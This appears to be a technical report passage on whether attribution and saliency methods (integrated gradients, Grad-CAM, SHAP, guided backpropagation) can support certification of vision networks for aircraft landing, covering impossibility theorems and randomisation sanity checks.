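Methods built for convolutional networks vary in how well they work on vision transformers. Plain and integrated gradients work without changes because a transformer is differentiable from end to end. Grad-CAM works if the user arranges the patch tokens of a late layer back into a grid, but 16-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image again give only a 14 by 14 grid. Guided backpropagation loses its purpose because most vision transformers use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLUs found in older networks. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that it behaved like the plain gradient in EfficientDet-D0, a detector without ReLUs.

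Another family of methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, passes the output backwards layer by layer using fixed rules that preserve the total. In simple networks, one version of DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients, but according to Sarpong and Commey this no longer holds in networks with attention layers or skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Transformers contain both, so an argument for trusting either method because it approximates the other does not transfer from an older landing network to its transformer-based successor.

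LibraGrad (Mehri et al., 2025) addresses a related fault in the gradients themselves. Attention and normalisation layers unbalance the backward signal, so the attributed shares no longer add up to the output. LibraGrad removes some backward paths and rescales others without changing the network's forward computation. As with guided backpropagation, the resulting map is no longer the network's true gradient, but LibraGrad's changes follow from an explicit requirement that the shares add up.

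Transformers have one advantage for methods based on masking. Because they process an image as a set of tokens, an engineer can leave out a region's tokens instead of painting the region grey, which might resemble asphalt. However, a network trained only on complete images may react to the missing tokens themselves.

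## What mathematics says an attribution can prove

Developers of attribution methods often defend them with axioms, which are formal properties that a fair division of a network's output among its inputs should have. Axioms are attractive as certification evidence because a proof that a method satisfies one holds for every network and every image, while testing covers only the cases tested. But axioms govern how the inputs' shares relate to each other and to the output, and a certification authority mostly needs to know how the network will respond when the scene changes.

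### The axioms and what they guarantee

Completeness, under which the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), gives one equation with 50,176 unknowns for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. Wang and colleagues list further axioms that researchers use to narrow the choice. In slightly sharpened form, they are:

- sensitivity: a feature gets a non-zero share if it is the only difference between image and baseline and the two outputs differ, and a share of zero if the network never reacts to it;
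- linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs;
- symmetry: two features that the network treats interchangeably, and that have equal values in the image and in the baseline, get equal shares;
- implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same shares.

Integrated gradients satisfy all of these properties, as do Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline. Linearity lets a company explain the average of several networks by averaging their attribution maps. Implementation invariance means that converting a network to run on the aircraft's hardware cannot change its map if the conversion leaves every output unchanged.

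The second half of the sensitivity axiom is the most useful for certification. It requires that if a network never reacts to the approach lights, their exact share is zero. A non-zero exact share therefore proves that the network reacts to them somewhere between the baseline and the image, and an engineer can report this as possible residual bias. A share of zero does not prove that the network ignores them. The function sin(2πx) rises and falls between x = 0 and x = 1, but it has the same value at both ends, so integrated gradients give x a share of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore regard the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient for a meaningful explanation.

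Even implementation invariance depends on how the user describes the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two handwritten-digit networks that give identical outputs, although one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps for them, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. When the baseline was a black image in both encodings, the maps matched. A certification file that records the baseline only as "zero" is therefore incomplete.

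### Equal shares and opposite behaviour

Suppose a network has one input x, the brightness of the approach lights, with 0 for lights that are off and 1 for their brightness in the current frame. Two candidate networks compute

f(x) = x and h(x) = x − 0.5 sin(2πx)

Both networks, f and h, return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Because x is the only feature, every complete method must give it a share of 1 in both networks. If the lights become 10 per cent brighter, f rises to 1.1 and h falls to about 0.81. An engineer who took the positive share to mean that brighter lights raise the score would be right about f and wrong about h, and could not use the attribution to distinguish them.

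Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general limitation of complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Their version of linearity is modest: if the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the share that its own function would get alone. They then consider an engineer who sees only the attribution and must decide between two ways the network might respond to a small change in one feature, such as rising or falling. For any decision rule the engineer could use,

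guaranteed detection rate ≤ worst-case false-alarm rate

Tossing a coin already achieves equality, with both rates at 50 per cent. The attribution therefore cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of variation under study. Second, the class of possible networks must contain functions that follow any chosen behaviour inside that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

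The proof constructs a network that reacts only to the feature in question and behaves in any desired way near the input. Completeness and linearity then require the feature's attribution to equal the network's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from the input changes that average, so the attribution can take any value. For example, with a baseline of x = 0, a network that outputs x everywhere has an attribution of 1 at x = 1. If the network still equals x near x = 1 but drops to −4 at x = 0, the attribution is 5. A network whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls.

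This result bears on all three of EASA's goals. Establishing the link between input and output requires knowing which way the output moves when the runway moves. On residual bias, Bilodeau and colleagues show in a corollary that the attribution cannot reliably distinguish a network that ignores a spurious feature from one that reacts to it. The absence of unintended behaviours is a claim about unexamined inputs, which attribution shares cannot support without further assumptions.

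A worst-case theorem does not show how often the methods fail on ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. When the baseline is widely spread and averages zero, the sign of the share at x = 1 contradicts the direction of the function in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. The error rate depends heavily on the baseline. With n = 2 and the single baseline value 0.8, which is close to the input, the same calculation gives an error of only about 2 per cent.

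They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tables of measurements and three collections of small images. They varied single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the attributions had indicated how the network would respond. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image experiments treated individual pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about attributions summed over a whole runway. The table experiments are a closer match for collision avoidance networks, which have only a handful of named inputs.

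### Narrower questions and direct queries

The theorem does not apply if the class of networks is restricted to linear models, whose behaviour all the common methods recover exactly. A landing network is far from linear, however, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that their result still holds under a weaker restriction on how fast the output may change.

Another defence is that critics apply attribution methods to questions the methods were not designed to answer. Sarpong and Commey regard the reported failures this way, and trace many of them to an unstated choice of baseline, perturbation or sampling. The gradient is designed to describe the effect of very small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can do so without error. In the example above, the gradient at x = 1 is 1 for f and about −2.1 for h, so it distinguishes the two. But it does not reliably predict the effect of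 large changes. Although h has a negative gradient at x = 1, it has risen to 2.25 at x = 1.75.

Completeness also guarantees that, if the baseline is the same frame with the approach lights retouched out, the shares add up to exactly the effect of removing the lights. But the engineer can get the same number without attribution by running the network once on each frame and subtracting the outputs.

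Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this idea of querying the network directly. Suppose that its output can change by at most L per unit of input, that a feature may vary by up to δ, and that an output change of ε would matter. An engineer who tries n random values of the feature will never raise a false alarm about a network that ignores it, and will detect one that reacts with a probability of at least

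1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5 per cent change in the feature and a 1 per cent change in the output, five runs detect the dependence with a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently, and is about 20,000 for ten pixels. Engineers can avoid this growth by varying one meaningful quantity, such as the brightness of all approach lights together. They still need a bound on L, which for a real network may be large or hard to establish. With L = 100, detecting the dependence with a probability of 90 per cent takes about 575 runs, and the result applies to only one frame.

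### Unchanged probabilities and altered gradients

A saliency map can also mislead because it explains a raw score while the network's decision depends on something else. Most classifiers turn their raw class scores fᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ), summed over all classes j

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, exp(g(x)). The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any differentiable function, this can turn the gradient map for a given image into any other map.

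For example, suppose a runway detector with two classes gives "runway" a score of 3L and "no runway" a score of 0, where L is the visibility of the approach lights. The probability of "runway" is 1 / (1 + exp(−3L)), which depends only on the lights. Now add g = 5R − 3L to both scores, where R is the visibility of the runway surface. The probability stays the same, but the "runway" score becomes 5R, and its gradient points only to the runway surface. A map of this gradient would hide the residual bias that EASA wants developers to detect, and would falsely suggest that the probability depends on the runway surface.

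*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in the VGG19 network. After the network was modified without changing its probabilities, Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores for a football highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

Users can avoid this fault by explaining either the probabilities or the difference between two classes' scores, because g cancels in both. Probabilities still have the drawback that led Simonyan and colleagues to prefer raw scores. A network that returns corner coordinates has no softmax, so it doesn't have this particular fault, but its gradients can still change a great deal when its outputs hardly change. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x) to a coordinate moves it by at most 0.01 but changes the gradient by up to 1.

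Gradients can be arbitrary, but Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that those of ordinary networks tend to outline objects because the raw scores also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 images with an extra objective that brought this implicit model closer to the real images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, while accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. A crisp outline of a runway may therefore reflect what the network has learned about how runways look, rather than how it distinguishes a runway from a road.

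### Backpropagation rules that lose the last layers

Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation replace the true gradient with their own rules. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain why many such methods produce nearly the same map whatever the final layers compute. Their theory concerns rules that pass back only positive contributions. Under these rules, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and the map results from a long chain of these multiplications.

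Every multiplication mixes the columns of the matrices before it in positive proportions, so the possible results lie in an ever narrower cone. Sixt and colleagues prove that the cone shrinks to a single direction if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. In an example with two positions, each layer keeps two thirds of a signal in its own position and sends one third to the other. The starting signals could be (1, 0) for the left runway corner and (0, 1) for the right. They become (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67) after one layer, and (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502) after five. Scaling for display removes any difference in overall strength, and the two maps look identical.

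Real networks have a finite number of layers, and convolutions slow the convergence, so Sixt and colleagues measured it in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For 200 images, they sent pairs of random signals back from the final layers and compared the directions in which they arrived. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, where 1 means the same direction. The methods also gave almost the same map for the correct class as for a randomly chosen one. Guided backpropagation is a separate case because its extra filter is not a matrix multiplication, but earlier theoretical work indicates that it tends to reconstruct the input image.

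DeepLIFT avoids this fault because its rule lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. Plain and integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are also unaffected, since they use the true gradient or treat the network as a black box. The fault undermines EASA's first goal, the input-output link. A landing network's last layers determine which corner a coordinate refers to, so a map that does not depend on those layers cannot explain any particular coordinate.

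*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more favourable to these methods. It notes that they have helped to find spurious correlations, and argues that their maps represent the input information used in the decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs. If so, a map might still draw an engineer's attention to the approach lights, but it could not show how much the lights contributed to the decision.

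### Where Grad-CAM puts the highlight

Grad-CAM uses true gradients but averages them over the whole grid before applying them. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that this averaging can highlight locations that contributed nothing to the score. Suppose a channel has two cells, a runway cell with the value 4 and a lights cell with the value 1, and the final layer multiplies them by 0 and 3 respectively. The score is 4 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, all of it from the lights. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1.5 and multiplies both cells by that average, which gives the runway 6 and the lights 1.5. The runway therefore appears four times as important as the lights.

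HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's proposed replacement, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives 0 and 3. It is provably correct for networks whose convolutional layers feed into one fully connected layer. In such a network, the score is a sum of cell values times weights, plus a constant. The gradients are those weights, so HiResCAM displays the terms of the sum. The guarantee covers the link between input and output, but only at the coarse resolution of the last grid.

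The guarantee depends on the architecture. If the network averages each channel over the whole grid before the final layer, as standard ResNets do, all the weights within a channel are equal, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. This averaging removes much of the information about location, so designers of a network that returns positions have reason to avoid it. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, as VGG does, there is no proof for either method. An applicant who submits Grad-CAM maps should therefore describe the network's final layers.

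Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on two networks that end in a single fully connected layer, using 1,449 photographs with 20 classes of object. In both networks, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions was largest for aeroplanes. But overall, the Grad-CAM maps covered the labelled objects slightly better than the HiResCAM maps did, by 31.8 to 29.1 per cent in one network. Good overlap with the runway is therefore not evidence that a map is faithful. If a network relies on the surroundings, its map should overlap poorly with the object, and a method that blurs the highlight towards the object conceals this form of residual bias.

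### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies his axioms once the value v(S) of every coalition of features is fixed. This uniqueness is the main theoretical argument for SHAP. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) challenged that argument by showing that even exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, so SHAP's approximations are not the cause of the problem.

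The challenge rests on a logical definition of relevance. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, look for minimal sets of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which could describe a warning that sounds when a system is armed and exactly one of three sensors reports traffic. If the system is armed and no sensor reports traffic, the warning stays silent, as it would if the system were not armed. The three sensor readings form the only minimal set that guarantees this prediction, so the arming switch is irrelevant.

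Yet the switch gets the largest Shapley value, 0.1719, against −0.1198 for each sensor. This is because v(S) here is the average output over all combinations of the features outside S. Fixing the switch to "armed" doubles the average from 3/16 to 3/8, since the warning can sound only when the system is armed. The Shapley value correctly describes the switch's effect on this average, but not what keeps the warning silent now.

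Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 per cent of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and in 11.9 per cent a relevant feature got a value of zero. An irrelevant feature had the largest value in only 1.9 per cent. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends the researchers' choice of definition for relevance on the grounds that it follows one used in logic since the 1990s, and that a feature irrelevant under this definition is also irrelevant if one considers only the smallest sufficient sets.

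*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the problem from yes-or-no outputs to models that return numbers, as landing networks do. In one example with two binary features, the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0, while the second feature's is 0.25. The paper also gives continuous and smooth functions with the same fault, so requiring the network to respond smoothly would not remove it.

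The same researchers then trace the fault to v(S) and defend Shapley's rule itself. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, propose setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees essentially the same output, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives the first feature a value of 1 and the second 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same definition and also attributes the flaws solely to the earlier choice of v(S).

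The corrected scores take a lot of computation, because deciding whether a set of features guarantees the output means reasoning about every possible value of the others. They are NP-hard to compute even for some simple classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to obtain. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also describes a variant that needs less computation, which replaces the output with a yes-or-no answer to whether it stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, the standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times. The variant never did, although it has no general guarantee.

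The dispute matters most for collision avoidance networks, where exact Shapley values are feasible to compute. An applicant could correctly call these values precise, but they are averages over a chosen set of encounters. To support the input-output link in one encounter, the applicant would have to prove which inputs determine the network's advice there. Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast such proofs with attribution methods because those methods estimate their scores heuristically.

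### Features that occur together

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across retraining all at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the features' shares add up to a total. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that there are equally good models that rely on the correlated features in opposite orders.

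Suppose one landing network relies more on the runway surface and another, trained on the same images to the same accuracy, relies more on the approach lights. A faithful ranking must put the surface first for the first network and the lights first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking cannot tie the two features. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof is formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

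An authority approves one fixed network, so it can give up stability across models and ask only for a ranking faithful to that network. By the theorem, such a ranking may not hold after retraining. Approach lights and runways appear together in most training images, so retraining can shift the network's reliance from one to the other without changing test accuracy. A company that retrains on more images therefore cannot reuse its old attribution maps as evidence about residual bias, even if the new network performs just as well.

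## Randomisation tests of attribution methods

A company that retrains its landing network needs new attribution maps, and these help only if they change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising a trained network's weights and computing its maps again. Some widely used methods produced almost the same maps as before.

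### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps for the same image before and after. Adebayo and colleagues ran three versions. The first randomised all layers at once. The second was a cascade that started at the output and randomised one more layer or block at each step until no trained weights remained. The third randomised a single layer and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

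The label test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares attribution maps from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other trained on shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the second network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for both networks cannot explain what the first one learned about the relationship between images and labels. The equivalent for a landing network would be to train a second network on frames paired with the runway corner coordinates of other frames.

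In their main experiments, the researchers used Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on these small networks.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which sort the pixels of each map by attribution and compare the two orders, one with the signs of the attributions and one without. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50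 photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero. A clearly positive value therefore means some structure has survived.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. On every network and dataset, their maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. This fits the theoretical finding that guided backpropagation, which guided Grad-CAM uses, tends to reconstruct the input image.

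Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks. The three measures that ignore signs or look at visible structure detected this resemblance to the original maps, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A pixel on the bird's outline might go from a strongly positive share to a strongly negative one and still be equally bright in a map that shows only the size of each share.

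Even for Grad-CAM, passing depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its structural similarity stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed, probably because its coarse, smooth maps resemble each other in most patches. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a crop-disease classifier, reports rank correlations under cascading randomisation for 40 images. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.39 after the final classifier layer was randomised and 0.18 for the fully randomised network. SmoothGrad's was 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the second, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were also randomised.

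In the label test, the maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map also changed visibly, but it still gave positive attribution to most of the digit when the network was trained on random labels. The integrated gradients map kept the outline of the digit and changed mainly in sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

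### Why edge-like maps are a danger for runways

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model or training data. Guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods least sensitive to the weights, produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's output.

A network with one convolutional layer shows how edges can get into a map without any training. Suppose it applies a single 3 × 3 filter w across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is then

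∂f/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i + k, j + l) × w(k, l), summed over k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if not. In a uniform area, such as a stretch of grass, neighbouring ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are active and others are not, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The edge stands out even if w is random.

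An attribution method that behaves like an edge detector is especially misleading on runway images. The runway's edge lines and threshold are among the sharpest edges in an approach frame, and a reviewer expects a sound network to use them. The method will highlight them whether the network locates the runway properly, guesses its position from the approach lights, or has random weights. In a photograph of a bird in a hedge, the map would also outline the twigs, which would alert the reviewer, but the grass or haze around a runway has few edges that would raise suspicion. The method may also highlight approach lights that the network ignores, because they are bright points on a dark background, and lead the reviewer to wrongly suspect residual bias.

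The same fault can occur with networks that output a number instead of a class. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age in months from a bone X-ray. The map from the trained network was nearly indistinguishable from the map from a copy with random weights.

### Object detectors

Padmanabhan and colleagues applied both tests to object detectors, which must locate objects as well as classify them. They used three detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They randomised each detector's weights in stages, starting with the last layers.

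They judged the maps of the fully randomised detectors by eye on six traits. A map lost a point for each of three undesirable traits it showed and gained a point for each it avoided. These traits were outlining edges, highlighting only the object in question and containing artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. A map also gained a point each for highlighting several objects, differing in texture from the trained detector's map and differing from it in range of values. A bonus brought the maximum to 7.

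| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation failed on every classifier in the 2018 study. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the detector mattered more than the attribution method, and they conclude that newer detectors are easier to explain. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient on that detector. Its top score there is therefore no reason to trust it on a landing network that contains ReLUs.

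The scoring is also too lenient for runway detectors. SSD512 received 5 out of 7 even though all four methods outlined edges when its weights were random. Outlining edges lowers the score by only two points, from +1 to −1, but it would be enough to disqualify a runway detector's attribution map.

When Faster R-CNN's weights were randomised, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard over the whole image. The pattern shifted, but structural similarity remained high because the checkerboards resembled one another. The maps for bounding-box coordinates had the same problem, which matters because a landing network outputs coordinates.

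The paper's verdicts conflict. Its discussion of results counts all the methods as passing the weight test because every map changed in some respect, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. An applicant who cites the study to support a method would have to state which criterion they mean.

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris, using random class labels and adding noise to the box coordinates. Every method produced different maps for this detector than for a properly trained one. But for some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity, so the researchers suggest testing each class separately. The usual rescaling of maps for display would remove a difference in intensity alone.

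### Whether the task decides the outcome

The weight test assumes that a trained network and a random one should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that whether they should depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond mostly to the strokes, and a trained network should too, so two similar maps could both be correct. The same might be true of ImageNet photographs, which typically show one centred object.

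They express this in the language of causal inference. The task influences both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so it confounds the comparison. Their corrected measure averages over possible tasks t:

effect(x) = Σ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] × P(t | x), summed over all tasks t

Here S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. The 2018 study in effect included only natural tasks.

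Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which the correct map is known. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. They also split a set of classes into two groups, placed a small photograph from each group side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients produced maps that differed clearly from those of a random network. With paired photographs, the trained network's maps highlighted only the relevant half.

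These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. They are less useful to an applicant, whose file will contain ordinary approach frames, most of them with one prominent runway. If trained and random networks produce matching maps on those frames, the maps are not evidence of what the trained network learned, whether the method or the task causes the match. A frame with two parallel runways would be more informative if the network's task is to locate only one of them, because there is no reason for a random network's map to highlight that runway over the other. Yona and Greenfeld think the test may be too weak a condition to distinguish between methods.

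Randomisation results also depend on the kind of input. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trace the mixed result for integrated gradients to the factor x − x′, the difference between the image and the baseline. This factor does not depend on the weights, so it copies the image's structure into the map whatever the network computes. When they left it out, the structural similarity between maps from the trained and randomised Inception networks fell to about half. In BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, integrated gradients changed after randomisation with or without the factor. BERT represents each word with many internal values, and adding up their attributions largely cancels the factor's effect.

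Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing attribution maps with and without the input multiplier. On a landing network, the comparison would show how much of a runway marking's brightness in the map comes from the white paint itself. On a collision avoidance network, the multiplier can inflate the attribution to an input that happens to lie far from its baseline.

### Noise, surviving features and revised tests

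Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a meaningless map can get an excellent mark. Structural similarity contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of matching patches in maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test reports a large change. Rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness. The gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which means that the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to its speckle.

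Their other objection is that randomising from the top layer down initially leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass beside a runway, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should show the grass as dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to remain influential after randomisation. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to the next unit under random weights.

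Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry a signal past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the raw class scores still correlated significantly with the original ones and the maps barely changed. A faithful map would not be expected to change much in that case. This part of the criticism weakens as the cascade reaches lower layers, since a fully random network has no trained lower layers.

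Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed gradients and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the weight test. They conclude that randomisation can establish only whether a map responds to the weights, and cannot rank the methods whose maps do.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, to reduce the effect of speckle, and randomises the network from the input layer upwards. These changes narrowed the largest gap in structural similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Gradient-based methods fell the most relative to the others.

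The efficient version compares only the trained and the fully random network:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A faithful map should become more disordered as the network is randomised, so q should be positive. By this measure, guided backpropagation scored better than the gradient methods. But a histogram discards position, so q would be zero if the highlight moved from the runway to the approach lights while the values stayed the same.

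Hedström and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how consistently the tests themselves behave under small and large disturbances. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranked slightly below a purely random attribution.

The attributions from all ten methods tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so all ten pass if the test requires only some response to the weights. Combined with Binder and colleagues' advice, this means that hardly any method would fail unless the authority and the applicant agree in advance how large the change must be.

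### Transformers and regression networks

New methods can still fail these tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a variant of LRP on VGG16 by randomising the last three feed-forward layers, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the attribution maps before and after. Binder and colleagues' argument would account for some similarity after such a limited change, but not for a map that does not depend on the layers that determine the predicted class.

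On vision transformers, the results differ between methods and between measures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the full cascade on ViT-B/16, a standard model of this type. One form of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with its original maps, the highest of all the methods. The paper also found that the routes of the backward calculation through the network had become as different as those of a fully random model. The calculation had therefore responded to the weights, but its projection onto the pixels concealed much of the change. This distinction helps researchers locate the fault but does not help a certification reviewer, who sees only the map.

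*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result of a randomisation test can depend heavily on the similarity measure. After full randomisation of a vision transformer for medical images, the network's built-in explanation map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a clear failure, but the most highlighted tenth of patches in the two maps had an overlap of only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1, 2) and (2, 1) rank their two patches in opposite order but have a similarity of 0.8. By cosine similarity, integrated gradients changed most (0.628), while RISE, the masking method on which D-RISE builds, and a form of attention rollout stayed close to 1, although their patch rankings also became less like the originals.

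Attention-based maps can also respond strongly to randomisation. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomising the attention layers of a small transformer destroyed the maps produced by the proposed method. However, the evidence consists of pictures, and readers had been misled by pictures about guided backpropagation.

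Fewer tests cover networks that return quantities. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) examines a weather-forecasting network similar to GraphCast, using five sets of random weights. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did fairly well, although integrated gradients has a poor reputation from work on image classifiers. The study covered a forecast for Hurricane Laura, 50 random forecast targets, and the 50 targets with the largest errors. It also compared each attribution map with the input. This control would suit runway images because it can reveal when a map merely reproduces the image.

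These findings and the bone-age example lead to opposite conclusions, but they involve different methods and different networks. Neither is enough to predict how a map for a runway corner would behave, so a company would have to run the test on its own landing network, separately for each of the eight coordinates.

### What a pass or a fail allows an applicant to claim

If a company submits maps that highlight the runway edges, and the authority finds that a copy of the network with random weights produces the same maps, the company can no longer use them to support the input-output link or to rule out residual bias. The maps would have looked just as convincing for a network that cannot find a runway. This result discredits the explanation, but the network may still be sound. To judge the method fairly, the authority should base its verdict on a test that randomises the whole network, not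 just a few upper layers, and compares maps that keep their positive and negative signs.

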